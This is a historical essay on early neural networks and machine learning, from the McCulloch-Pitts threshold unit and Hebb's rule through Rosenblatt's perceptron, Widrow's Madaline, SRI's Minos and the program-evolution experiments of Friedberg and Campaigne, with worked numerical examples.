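# The limits of early neural networks, and predictions of when machine intelligence would arrive

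## Learning, self-organisation and evolution in machines before the perceptron

An artificial neural network is a machine or program made of many simple units, each a rough imitation of a nerve cell. The units send signals to one another, and the strengths of their connections determine what the network does. In most networks, a training procedure adjusts these strengths using examples. Researchers set out the basic ideas in the 1940s and built the first sizeable machines in the late 1950s. By 1970 most of the field had abandoned the approach as too limited and turned to programs that reason by explicit rules. Several of the field's leaders expected these programs to reach human intelligence within a generation, but the programs did not. Researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s, and the large language models of the 2020s are neural networks.

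A smaller group of researchers tried another way to build machines that improve without a designer. They made many versions of a program, tested them, kept the better ones and varied those again. Both ideas predate the machines they became famous for.

### The threshold unit

In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, asked what a net of nerve cells could compute if one ignored nearly everything about real cells. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) makes five assumptions. A cell either fires or stays silent. It fires when impulses reach a fixed number of its synapses (the contacts through which other cells act on it) at nearly the same moment. The only significant delay is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse stops the cell from firing, however many other synapses are active. The structure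 of the net never changes.

Later researchers used a version called the threshold unit, which replaces the count of synapses with a weighted sum. Each input is 1 (on) or 0 (off). The unit multiplies each input by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total passes a set value, the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Take a unit with a threshold of 1.5 and two inputs, A and B, each with weight 1. With only A on, the sum is 1 and the unit stays silent. With both on, the sum is 2 and it fires. The unit therefore computes "A and B". Lower the threshold to 0.5 and the same unit computes "A or B". Now add a third input, C, with weight −2. Whenever C is on, the sum cannot rise above 0, so C works as a veto, just like an inhibitory synapse in the 1943 scheme. (McCulloch and Pitts proved that inhibition by veto and inhibition by subtraction are interchangeable, apart from differences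 in timing.)

McCulloch and Pitts showed that a formula of propositional logic, built from "and", "or" and "not", can describe the behaviour of any net without loops. They also showed how to build a net from a formula, provided the formula is false when all its parts are false, since a cell cannot fire unless something excites it. Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for an instant, but cold if it stays there. In their net, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not on the next step. The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. Nets with loops can do more, because activity can circulate in them and preserve a trace of the past. A net with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute whatever a Turing machine can,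 which is whatever any digital computer can compute in principle.

All of this requires somebody to work out which connections the task needs and put them there. McCulloch and Pitts did consider learning. They supposed that a contact too weak to have any effect might become an ordinary synapse if it happened to be active while the receiving cell fired. They then proved that a fixed net with loops can imitate any net with alterable synapses of this kind, and went on with fixed nets. They said explicitly that the equivalence was formal and did not explain how brains learn. The proof is sound as logic, but it does not show how a machine could pick up a skill that nobody knows how to write down.

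### Hebb's rule

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb built a theory of mind around changing connections between nerve cells. He postulated that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, some growth or chemical change makes the first more effective at firing the second. Hebb thought the most likely change was a larger area of contact between the two cells, but admitted he had no direct evidence for it. If the postulate holds, cells that often fire together will come to excite one another, and the group can stay active for perhaps half a second after the stimulus has gone. Hebb called such a group a cell assembly and thought it was the physical basis of a perception or an idea.

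Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces Hebb's rule to his 1932 master's thesis. In that version, an excited neuron increased its discharge to active neurons and decreased its discharge to inactive ones. The postulate in Hebb's 1949 book keeps only the increase.

The unit with the threshold of 1.5 shows why this matters. It starts with two weights of 1 and computes "A and B". Suppose that each time an active input helps to fire the unit, its weight grows by 0.1. (Hebb's postulate contains no numbers; engineers supplied them later.) After A and B have been on together six times, both weights are 1.6. Now either input can fire the unit by itself, so it computes "A or B". Nobody wanted this change, and no mistake prompted it. Hebb's rule strengthens the connections that help to fire the unit, whether or not the output is right. Training a machine for a particular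 task also requires a way to decide which connections deserve credit or blame for a result. Researchers later named this the credit assignment problem, and it recurs through most of the history that follows.

### Turing's unorganised machines and the child machine

A year before Hebb's book, the British mathematician Alan Turing described how a network could be organised by training. In *Intelligent machinery*, Turing (1948) defined an "unorganised machine" as a network of simple neuron-like elements with largely random connections, and suggested that the cortex of a human infant is such a machine, which education then organises. He described simple examples and a way of training them by rewards and punishments. In one case he continued the process until the machine's organisation resembled that of the ACE, the electronic computer he had designed. Turing held that, given enough elements,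 suitable training could in principle enable such a network to do anything a Turing machine can do, though this claim did not specify how long the training would take.

Turing returned to education in 1950, in the essay that introduced the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The argument starts with the amount of programming work required. Turing would have been surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. Turing could program about a thousand digits a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years would produce roughly a billion digits if none of their work was discarded, so Turing thought a faster method was desirable.

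Turing's faster method was to write a program that imitates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that little would have to be programmed by hand. He did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He thought the process should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

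Turing also noticed a flaw in teaching by reward and punishment alone. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore proposed also giving the machine orders in a symbolic language. One version of the child machine would have a complete system of logical inference built in. Turing had proposed randomly connected networks in 1948, but by 1950 he was willing to start from logic instead.

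Turing had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### Learning in one machine, evolution across many

Turing's proposal combines learning and evolution, which work quite differently. In learning, one machine persists, and its adjustable parts change because of what happens to it. In evolution, a variant may stay the same throughout its trial, while the population changes as altered copies of good variants replace poor ones. A learning rule can use the details of a particular mistake, but only if somebody has found a way to trace the mistake to a connection. Evolution needs only an assessment of each variant as a whole, but it takes a great many trials, most of which bring no improvement.

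Nils Aall Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician, ran experiments on evolution without learning on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953, 1954 and 1956. According to Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, Barricelli set up a ring of 512 cells in the machine's memory. Each cell was empty or held an eight-bit number, and the first numbers came from a shuffled pack of cards. In each generation, every number moved or copied itself to a place that depended on the numbers around it, so a number could reproduce only with the help of different ones. Other rules determined what happened when two numbers collided.

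Over thousands of generations, stable groups of numbers formed, reproduced, and repaired themselves after Barricelli deleted some of their members. In the first runs, single numbers that were parasitic on the larger groups multiplied until evolution stopped, and Barricelli had to change the rules of reproduction to limit them. Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, the exchange of numbers between groups, although mutations were much more frequent. Barricelli concluded that mutation and selection alone were not enough.

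Barricelli's experiments are good evidence that something like Darwinian evolution can happen inside a computer. But his groups of numbers had no task to perform and simply persisted or disappeared, so the experiments did not show whether anyone could steer evolution towards a useful program. Other people took up that question from 1958.

### What "self-organising" meant around 1960

By the end of the 1950s, researchers shared the term "self-organising system" for a system whose useful structure arises from experience instead of a designer's plan. Yovits and Cameron (1960), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, published the proceedings of an interdisciplinary conference on the subject held on 5 and 6 May 1959. Asaro, in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, notes that those attending included Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who founded artificial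 intelligence as a field of programs and symbols. McCulloch also attended, as did Frank Rosenblatt, whose learning network, the perceptron, was then new. They presented their work as parts of one enterprise, though they would soon compete for money and students.

In June 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory organised a second meeting, on the principles of self-organisation, at Allerton House in Illinois. The guests included the economist Friedrich Hayek. The Information Systems Branch of the US Office of Naval Research paid for the meeting, and shared the cost of a third conference with the Armour Research Foundation in Chicago. The third conference's proceedings, *Self organizing systems, 1962* (1962), run to 563 pages, compared with 322 for the 1959 volume. The office sponsored one more symposium, in California in November 1963, but by the end of that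 year it had abruptly stopped funding von Foerster's laboratory.

A puzzle from physics helped unite the participants. If disorder tends to increase, how can anything become more orderly by its own activity? Von Foerster answered in 1959 that an organism, or a machine of the right kind, takes in energy and order from its surroundings and builds up order locally, while disorder grows in the world at large. This is correct, but it applies to many things. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask's examples included a marsh, a colony of micro-organisms, a research team and a man. Pask (1960) argued in *The Natural History of Networks* that people can use such a system only by interacting with it, much as a trainer does with an elephant, and that asking where in the network a given behaviour resides is probably meaningless. He also sketched a model, close to Hebb's rule with forgetting added, in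 which a path carries signals more easily after use and fades with disuse.

Murray Babcock, a doctoral student of von Foerster, built the machine that came nearest to the idea. His Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton consisted of electronic neurons on the McCulloch–Pitts pattern, joined by links that grew stronger with use. When activity ran low, a module fed in random signals. Asaro remarks that the device measured nothing and performed no task that anybody needed done. Its builders more or less intended this, since a machine designed to reach a chosen result would have been organised by someone else. But without an intended result, they had no way to test how well the machine worked.

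The field soon split into connectionism, which seeks intelligence in networks of simple units whose connections are learned, and symbolic AI, which seeks it in programs that manipulate explicit symbols by rules. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, writes that neural networks are "not programmed, but 'trained'", whereas a symbolic program applies operations to structures that its author has defined. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, describe Newell and Simon as working backwards from deliberate reasoning and problem-solving, while McCulloch and Rosenblatt started from nerve cells. (The same review mistakenly credits the perceptron to McCulloch and Pitts, whose units had fixed connections; the perceptron was designed to change its connections.) The division was never as clean as the names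 suggest, since the McCulloch-Pitts nets of 1943 compute formulas of logic and Turing's child machine could have been built using either approach.

### Four kinds of limit

Critics of learning machines have often called them brittle. The word seems to have become common only in the 1980s, as a complaint about expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge in hand-written rules. When applied to the machines of 1960, this later label covers four complaints that have different causes and solutions.

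A limit of representation means that no setting of the weights will produce the required output. For example, a single threshold unit with inputs A and B cannot be set to fire only when exactly one input is on. It must not fire when both are off, so its threshold cannot be below 0. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so that the unit fires when only that input is on. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

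Three units can detect when A or B is present but not both. One fires for A without B, another fires for B without A, and the third fires if either of those two does. Suitable weights exist, so the limit lies in training, which has to find them. If the weights start out wrong, the teacher sees only that the final answer is wrong. The first two units form a hidden layer, meaning that the examples do not specify their correct outputs. Neither Hebb's rule nor a punishment from Turing's teacher shows which of them to change.

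A method that works may still be limited by scale if the resources it needs grow too fast. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that, for any pattern of inputs except the one with everything off, one can construct a cell that fires only for that pattern. A large enough net can therefore sort patterns in any way, using one cell for each pattern to which it should respond. With 20 inputs there are about a million patterns. With 400 inputs, the number of points in a coarse 20 by 20 picture, there are more than 10^120, far too many for such a net ever to be built.

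Brittleness in the strict sense is failure when conditions change slightly. The unit that computes "A and B" with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 works correctly when its inputs are at full strength. If both signals fade by 30 per cent, their sum is only 1.4 and the unit fails to fire. A threshold of 1.2 would have worked in both conditions.

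## The perceptron and the limits its builders found, 1957 to 1966

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, proposed the perceptron in 1957, and the US Office of Naval Research began supporting the project that July. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt described the perceptron as primarily a brain model, not an invention for recognising patterns. He used "perceptron" as a generic term, like "neutron" or "electron", for a whole family of networks, although people asked him how "Perceptron" was performing as if there were only one.

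### Random features and adjustable weights

A perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units register light at the points of an artificial retina. Association units are threshold units, and each receives signals from a few sensory units, about ten in many of the systems Rosenblatt studied. These connections have weights of +1 or −1 and usually start from randomly chosen points. The association units send signals to a response unit, which gives the machine's answer. Training changes only the weights on the connections to the response unit.

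Each association unit therefore detects an arbitrary feature of the picture. One unit might fire, for example, when two particular points are lit and a third is dark. The response unit adds up the evidence from hundreds of such features. Rosenblatt made the wiring random because the brain's connections seemed to become increasingly random beyond the first visual areas.

The first version of the perceptron learned by a rule close to Hebb's, in which an association unit gained strength whenever it was active. A trainer could force the right response, so that the units leading to it gained most. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, after being shown 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a figure from the training set correctly with probability 0.92 and a new square or circle with probability 0.85. Simulations on an IBM 704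 computer confirmed the main predictions. Without a trainer, however, the same perceptron came to give one response to everything.

The public demonstration of July 1958 was also a simulation on the 704, since nobody had yet built the machine. Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) include a description of the task in *perceptron*, a book of poems made partly from old press reports. The program had to distinguish cards with squares on the left half from cards with squares on the right half, and by newspaper accounts it began to do so after about 50 trials. This is one of the easiest possible visual tasks, since a single threshold unit connected directly to the retina could do it with a weight of +1 for every point on the left and −1 for every point on the right. The demonstration showed a program learning a distinction from examples, but it gave little support to the much larger claims that newspapers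 reported.

### The learning rule

By 1960 Rosenblatt had a better rule, which changes the weights only after a mistake. If the response unit doesn't fire when it should, the trainer adds a fixed amount to the weight of every active input. If the unit fires when it shouldn't, the trainer subtracts the same amount. The change in each weight is η(t − o)x, where x is the input (1 or 0), o the unit's output, t the correct output and η the step size.

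Rosenblatt's response units had a threshold fixed at zero, which can prevent them from computing even "A and B". He noted that such a unit cannot respond positively to two inputs together and negatively to each alone, because two negative weights cannot have a positive sum. The usual remedy is to train the threshold along with the weights, lowering it by one step when the unit wrongly stays off and raising it by one step when it wrongly fires. This is equivalent to adding an input that is always on and training its weight like the others.

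Suppose a unit with an adjustable threshold has to learn "A and B". Both weights and the threshold start at 0, and each correction changes a value by 1. The trainer presents the four cases in the same order each round: both inputs on, A alone, B alone, neither. With both on, the sum is 0, which does not exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly fails to fire. The correction raises both weights to 1 and lowers the threshold to −1. A alone then wrongly makes the unit fire, so A's weight and the threshold both return to 0. B alone also makes it fire, so B's weight returns to 0 and the threshold rises to 1. With neither input on, the unit correctly does not fire. The table gives the values at the end of each round.

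| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Threshold | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The number of mistakes goes up and down before it reaches zero, and then nothing changes. The result is correct, but B alone brings the sum exactly to the threshold, so a slightly stronger signal from B would make the unit fire when it should not. A trainer can avoid this by accepting an answer only if the sum differs from the threshold by at least a chosen margin.

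### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem applies to a perceptron with fixed features and a finite set of training patterns. It assumes that some setting of the adjustable weights classifies all the patterns correctly, and that every pattern keeps recurring during training. Under these conditions, the error-correction rule reaches a correct setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights and the order of the patterns. The theorem also covers training with a margin. Rosenblatt acknowledged that his first proof was not rigorous, and several colleagues contributed to later proofs.

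A simpler form of the proof, now standard, shows why the rule works. The unit's two weights, followed by its threshold with the sign reversed, form a list of three numbers. One solution for "A and B" is (1, 1, −1.5). The proof compares the current list with this solution by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Each correction raises the total by at least 0.5, because the solution is on the right side of its threshold by at least 0.5 in all four cases.

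The total cannot keep rising at this rate, because it can never exceed the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The current list grows slowly, because each correction pushes against the answer that the current weights give and so adds at most 3 to the sum of their squares. After N corrections, the total is at least 0.5N but no larger than √(3N) × √4.25, so N is at most 51. The run in the table took 12 corrections.

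The theorem does not guarantee that learning will be quick, and Rosenblatt called his own bounds on the number of corrections generally poor estimates. It also does not cover patterns outside the training set. If no setting of the weights classifies every training pattern correctly, the mistakes will continue and the weights will never settle. A trainer who sees mistakes continue therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether more training will eventually succeed.

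The earlier kind of training had no comparable guarantee. Rosenblatt gave an example in which the trainer reinforces the correct response every time, whether or not the machine has made a mistake. One pattern, which should get a positive response, activates units 1 and 3. Another, which should get a negative response, activates units 2 and 3. If the positive pattern appears ten times as often, the shared unit gains ten steps for each one it loses. After ten positive presentations and one negative, unit 3 has a weight of 9 and unit 2 a weight of −1, so the negative pattern produces a sum of 8 and gets the wrong response. Error correction avoids this because it stops adding to the weights once the frequent pattern gets the right answer.

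### Exclusive-or and the cost of more features

The exclusive-or function, "A or B but not both", fails the theorem's condition when a single unit receives A and B directly. Let a and b be the weights and θ the threshold. The four cases require:

- neither input on, unit silent: 0 ≤ θ
- only A on, unit fires: a > θ
- only B on, unit fires: b > θ
- both on, unit silent: a + b ≤ θ

The first three together give a + b > 2θ ≥ θ, which contradicts the fourth, so no amount of training can help.

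The same point can be shown on a square whose corners are the four cases, with A along one side and B along the other. A threshold unit divides the square with a straight line and fires for the corners on one side of it. Exclusive-or puts diagonally opposite corners in the same class, so no straight line can separate the two classes. A classification is linearly separable if a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more inputs, can separate its classes. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 14 are linearly separable. With three inputs the figure is 104 out of 256, and with four it is 1,882 out of 65,536, less than 3 per cent.

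A complete perceptron has association units between the retina and the response unit, and two suitable ones are enough to compute exclusive-or. Rosenblatt proved that, with enough association units, a perceptron can represent any classification of the patterns on its retina. Like McCulloch and Pitts's nets, his construction uses one unit for every possible pattern, and he called it clearly uneconomical. He also proved that a perceptron with fewer association units than patterns cannot represent every classification of those patterns, so the number of units limits what it can represent.

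### The Mark I

The laboratory's engineers built the Mark I perceptron at the end of the 1950s. It filled a room and had 400 photocells in a 20 by 20 array, 512 association units and 8 response units. Each adjustable weight was a potentiometer, a variable resistor like a volume knob, turned by a small electric motor. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes how to erase what the machine had learned. Operators turned a switch, waited about ten minutes until they could no longer hear the motors, then repeated the process at the next setting. They could show the machine a picture through its camera or set the input points by hand with switches.

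Rosenblatt reported that the Mark I learned to identify eight large block letters that appeared at random places over much of the retina. In another experiment, it learned all 26 letters in a fixed position, which was about the limit of its capacity. It used five response units, so that each letter had its own combination of on and off. The experimenters also tried to teach it the alphabet in two typefaces at once, but it never scored above about 85 per cent. On tasks this hard, the machine was likely to misidentify a letter moved from the place where it had learned it. The choice of code also mattered, since the machine could sometimes learn one assignment of on-off combinations to letters but not another.

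A film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher training a perceptron to tell men's faces from women's, using one switch for "man" or "woman" and another for "right" or "wrong". According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*, the machine classified George Harrison, who had long hair, as a woman, and the researcher marked the answer wrong.

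The perceptron's trouble with moving letters follows from its design. It treats two pictures as alike if they activate many of the same association units, which depends mainly on how many lit points the pictures share. A square on the left of the retina and an identical square on the right share none. Rosenblatt found that the perceptron had essentially no ability to carry a response over from one to the other, so the trainer had to show each shape in all the places where it might later appear. He thought that perceptrons with more layers, or with connections among the association units, could learn which pictures tend to follow one another as things move, and then treat those pictures as alike. He had equations for such systems but admitted that he had few worked examples.

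### Rosenblatt's list and Minsky's objection

*Principles of Neurodynamics* contains some of the clearest early criticism of the perceptron. One example is adding up a million digits. A perceptron that takes in the whole sequence at once has to represent all 10^1,000,000 possible sequences. A person or a computer adding one digit at a time needs to track only the running total and the next digit, and about 10^8 states are enough for that. Rosenblatt concluded that a perceptron could in principle learn to reproduce a computer's answers, but would not acquire the computer's logic. If the trainer left out one of the possible programs, the perceptron would probably fail on it.

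Near the end of the book, Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems. They included predicting how fast error correction works, estimating the probability that a given perceptron can solve a given problem, and finding an efficient way to train the connections that come before the last layer. He considered most of these "mopping-up" work, but he called two others the most baffling obstacles to any advance towards abstract thought. These were problem thirteen, separating a figure from its background, and problem fourteen, forming abstract concepts and recognising topological or metrical relations, such as whether a square lies inside a circle. A perceptron that could recognise several shapes was prone to errors when they appeared together, because its response unit added up features from the whole picture with no record of which object they belonged to.

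Rosenblatt referred his readers to an article by the MIT mathematician Marvin Minsky for the views of "the loyal opposition". In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 1961, Minsky accepted that a layer of adjustable weights is a good way to combine evidence. If the features are independent, adding up a suitable weight for each gives the most probable classification. His objection was about where the features came from. He thought networks with simple random connections could probably never recognise a class such as "figures having two separated parts".

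Filling a small gap in a long, winding line joins two parts into one, unless the ends already meet somewhere else. The same few points can therefore determine whether the line is connected in one picture and make no difference in another, so no fixed weight for them will be right in both. A useful feature would have to do much of the work of tracing the line. Minsky thought that random wiring was extremely unlikely to produce enough such features, and that a perceptron could not find better ones or combine its features in any way except addition.

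Minsky's argument was about probability, and he did not yet have a proof. He and Seymour Papert published theorems on the subject in 1969. His argument is compatible with Rosenblatt's result that suitable features always exist, because that result requires an impractically large number of them. The two men also largely agreed on what was missing. Minsky wanted programs that divide a scene into parts and describe how they are related, and Rosenblatt listed the perceptron's inability to separate the parts of a complex scene among its main deficiencies. Rosenblatt hoped to get this ability from networks with feedback, while Minsky looked to programs that manipulate symbolic descriptions.

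Engineers who built similar machines also disliked the random wiring. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, took a small learning machine to Cornell and gave it a problem that the Mark I then struggled with. He told Olazaran in an interview decades later that random connections broke up whatever structure a pattern had, and that he could never convince Rosenblatt of this.

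### Training the layer before the last

The obvious remedy for inadequate random features was to let the machine learn its features too. J. K. Hawkins argued for this in a 1961 review of self-organising systems, which Olazaran quotes. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single adjustable layer and called these limits "extremely severe". He thought networks with several layers were the most attractive way forward, but added that nobody had found a general way to decide what the intermediate layers should learn.

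The learning rule requires the correct output of the unit it is correcting, and nobody knows this for association units, which form a hidden layer. Trying small changes to the weights doesn't help much either, because a unit's output changes only when its sum crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, raising the sum from 1.1 to 1.2 has no effect on later units, while raising it from 1.45 to 1.55 switches the unit on and may change the final answer. Minsky described this as a common trouble with hard problems, where a small change usually makes either no difference or a large one, so a method that looks for gradual improvement has little to guide it.

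Rosenblatt approached the problem with a small network of two sensory, two association and two response units, in which each sensory unit should turn on a different response unit. If all the weights start out equal, the two association units behave identically, and any rule that treats identical units identically will give them the same corrections. They can then never take on the different roles the task requires, so such a rule cannot succeed from every starting point. Unequal starting weights would avoid this problem, so the example does not show that all rules that don't use randomness are useless.

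Rosenblatt's own solution relied on chance. He called it a back-propagating error correction procedure, because it passes corrections from the response units back towards the retina. In his experiments, the program corrected the last layer first, and went further back only if the answer was still wrong. An association unit that was firing and contributing to the mistake then received, with a high probability such as 0.9, a correction that tended to switch it off. A silent unit that would have helped received the opposite correction with a lower probability, such as 0.3. Other silent units received it with a probability of about 0.1, so that no unit would stay inactive permanently. The later method called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error instead of relying on chance.

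Rosenblatt proved that the procedure eventually finds a solution, with probability 1, if one exists and the weights in the last layer are bounded. This guarantee is weak because, as he pointed out, changing every weight at random until the mistakes stop will also eventually succeed if the weights are bounded. In tests on telling horizontal bars from vertical ones, the procedure helped some small networks. But if the program changed the first layer too readily, learning was slower than when that layer was left unchanged, because the features shifted before the last layer had learned to use them. Finding an efficient way to train the earlier layers was fourth on Rosenblatt's list of problems, among the "mopping-up" problems. Researchers had no widely used solution until the 1980s.

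### Widrow's Madaline

Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published a learning rule in 1960 for a single unit they called the Adaline, which had outputs of +1 and −1. Rosenblatt's rule makes a correction of the same size after every mistake, but Widrow and Hoff's makes a correction proportional to the error, which is the desired output minus the weighted sum before the threshold. If the desired output is +1, a sum of −0.2 gives an error of 1.2 and a sum of −2 gives an error of 3.

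They then combined several Adalines into a machine called the Madaline. In its basic form, all the Adalines receive the same inputs, and the machine gives the majority's answer. Suppose the answer should be +1 but three out of five Adalines give −1. Changing one of those three is enough to correct the answer, and the training procedure picks the one whose sum is closest to giving +1. Another student, William Ridgway, found that this usually led to a solution if one existed. The procedure worked because the second layer was a fixed majority vote, so the designers could work out which changes in the first layer would correct the answer.

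In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for a Madaline whose second layer was adjustable as well:

1. Present a pattern and compare the machine's outputs with the desired ones. If they agree, go on to the next pattern.
2. If they differ, look for the smallest number of first-layer units whose outputs could be reversed to make the final outputs correct. Where there is a choice, take the units that need the least change.
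3. Adjust the weights of those units by the Widrow-Hoff rule.
4. If no combination of reversals in the first layer would work, adjust the second layer.

For example, three first-layer units might have sums of +0.2, −0.9 and +1.5, and therefore outputs of +1, −1 and +1. A second-layer unit with a threshold of 0 gives each of these outputs a weight of 1, so it outputs +1. If it should output −1, reversing either the first unit or the third would correct it. The procedure reverses the first because its sum is closer to zero.

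That choice disturbs the weights least, but the first unit may be the one that responded correctly to all the other patterns. The convergence theorem for a single layer depends on a fixed solution, and every correction brings the weights closer to it in a definite sense. With two adjustable layers, the right output for a first-layer unit depends on the second-layer weights, which also change. Widrow had no measure of progress that was certain to improve with each correction, so he had no proof that the corrections would ever stop.

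Widrow reported that the procedure worked well in experiments with three units in the first layer and one in the second. The group tried many variants on larger networks but never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that, except for machines with a fixed second layer, the group "tried to adapt layered neural nets, and never succeeded."

### Minos

Charles Rosen and his colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California, ran into the same problem with a bigger machine called Minos. They worked on it from 1960 to 1965, mostly with US Army money. They replaced Rosenblatt's random connections with an optical system, partly because physiologists had recently found cells in the visual systems of cats and frogs that respond to particular local features. In the first version, 100 lenses projected copies of the picture through 100 different masks,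 each designed to pick out some feature. The 100 signals went to 66 threshold units through 6,600 adjustable weights made from magnetic cores. The engineers divided the threshold units into groups of eleven, and the majority in each group determined that group's output.

In an early test, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five mistakes per pass when a projector fault ended the test. It had trained on these same slides, so the result doesn't show how well it would have sorted new ones. The group also said that it still needed a technique for handling overlapping figures, a problem close to number thirteen on Rosenblatt's list.

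The SRI researchers knew that Minos could make more classifications if its majority decision gave some units more weight than others. Nils Nilsson, the group's leading theorist, wrote in 1965 that nobody knew of an efficient procedure for training these second-layer weights together with those of the first layer. Rosen later told Olazaran that everybody in the group knew about the problem and that they never solved it. Minos had almost thirteen times as many adjustable weights as the Mark I, but they were still all in one layer.

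## Early attempts to evolve programs, 1958 to 1970

The builders of Minos and the Madaline got stuck because nobody knew what the units in an earlier layer should do. Evolutionary search avoids that problem because it only requires testing each finished variant. Turing had drawn the analogy with natural selection in 1950, and by 1958 a few people had enough computer time to try evolving actual programs.

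### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, an American mathematician, published the first part of *A Learning Machine* in IBM's research journal in January 1958. He simulated a very small computer and gave it tasks such as computing the AND of two stored bits and putting the answer in a particular place. A generator filled the program's 64 locations with random instructions. The computer ran the program, and a monitoring routine checked the answer.

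To make the machine learn from these guesses, Friedberg kept a score, called a success number, for each instruction that might occupy a given location. When a program succeeded, its instructions became more likely to appear in later trials, so the machine increasingly used the instruction most often associated with success in each location. Because it changed one instruction at a time, most of a program survived from one trial to the next.

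Friedberg's machine learned a few very simple tasks. But Campaigne (1959) noted in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning* that it made several hundred thousand errors before its first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. According to Minsky, it took about a thousand times as long as a procedure that writes a completely new random program after each failure.

A learning machine can do much worse than guessing because it can keep repeating the same fault. Suppose a program opens with a jump that skips everything useful. A new random program would probably not have that fault, but a machine that changes one of 64 instructions at a time may keep it for dozens of trials, all of which fail for the same reason. The scores can also be misleading. A program that always outputs 0 computes "and" correctly for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. If the four pairs are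 equally common, its instructions receive credit three times out of four, though they do nothing towards the task.

In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to improve the machine by changing how it generated and scored programs, and sometimes by giving it a few useful instructions to start with. By Minsky's account, the improved machine did only a little worse than chance. Friedberg and his colleagues also ran machines without the scores, which generally did less well, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had merely made the search take larger and more random steps, which brought its performance closer to chance.

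Both sides could be right, because they were making different comparisons. Scores may help a machine that changes its program in small steps, but that machine may still do worse than one that replaces the whole program every time. Still, a learning method has to beat chance before it is worth using, and this one had not. The clearest success in the 1959 paper came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty, and Minsky pointed out that this demonstration did not use the scores.

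### Campaigne's experiments and the million hours

Howard Campaigne, of American University in Washington, ran similar experiments with a smaller machine. His programs could load a word, store it, reverse all its bits, or jump to another line if the word was positive. Most had 16 lines, with 64 possible instructions for each line, which makes 2^96 possible programs. The usual task was to copy a word from one place to another. Campaigne estimated from his results that about one program in 4,000 could do it.

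He compared three ways of responding to a failure:

| Response to a failure | Trials or errors before success |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole program at random | about 2,500 |
| Rewrite one instruction, taking each in turn | about 6,000 |
| Rewrite one instruction, chosen by success numbers | over 100,000 |

Campaigne had reproduced Friedberg's embarrassing result on a different machine, since rewriting the whole program at random was the fastest method. Changing it in small steps took more than twice as long, and using success numbers took at least forty times as long. Campaigne thought success numbers were inappropriate here because a line of code does not work on its own. To copy a word, a program must "load" from the right place and then "store" to the right place. If the "load" is correct but the "store" is wrong, the program fails as completely as if both were wrong.

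Campaigne also found that learning came abruptly, in what he called a "flash of insight", and that its speed depended heavily on luck. In 40 runs with programs of only two lines, the slowest took 160 times as long as the fastest. The median was about 550 trials, but he considered it unfair to allow only as many lines as the task needed, since that gives away part of the answer.

Campaigne opened his paper by calculating how long Friedberg's machine would need to learn a task made up of two tasks, each as hard as the one it had learned. It would take several hundred thousand times as long, "perhaps a million computer hours". If a program does each task once in N trials, independently of the other, it does both only once in N² trials. With N at 300,000, that is 90 billion trials, and the computer would have to run 25 a second to finish them in a million hours, or about 114 years. If it could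 instead test the tasks separately, and keep the solution to one while looking for the other, it would need only about 2N trials, or 600,000, which would take less than seven hours at the same speed.

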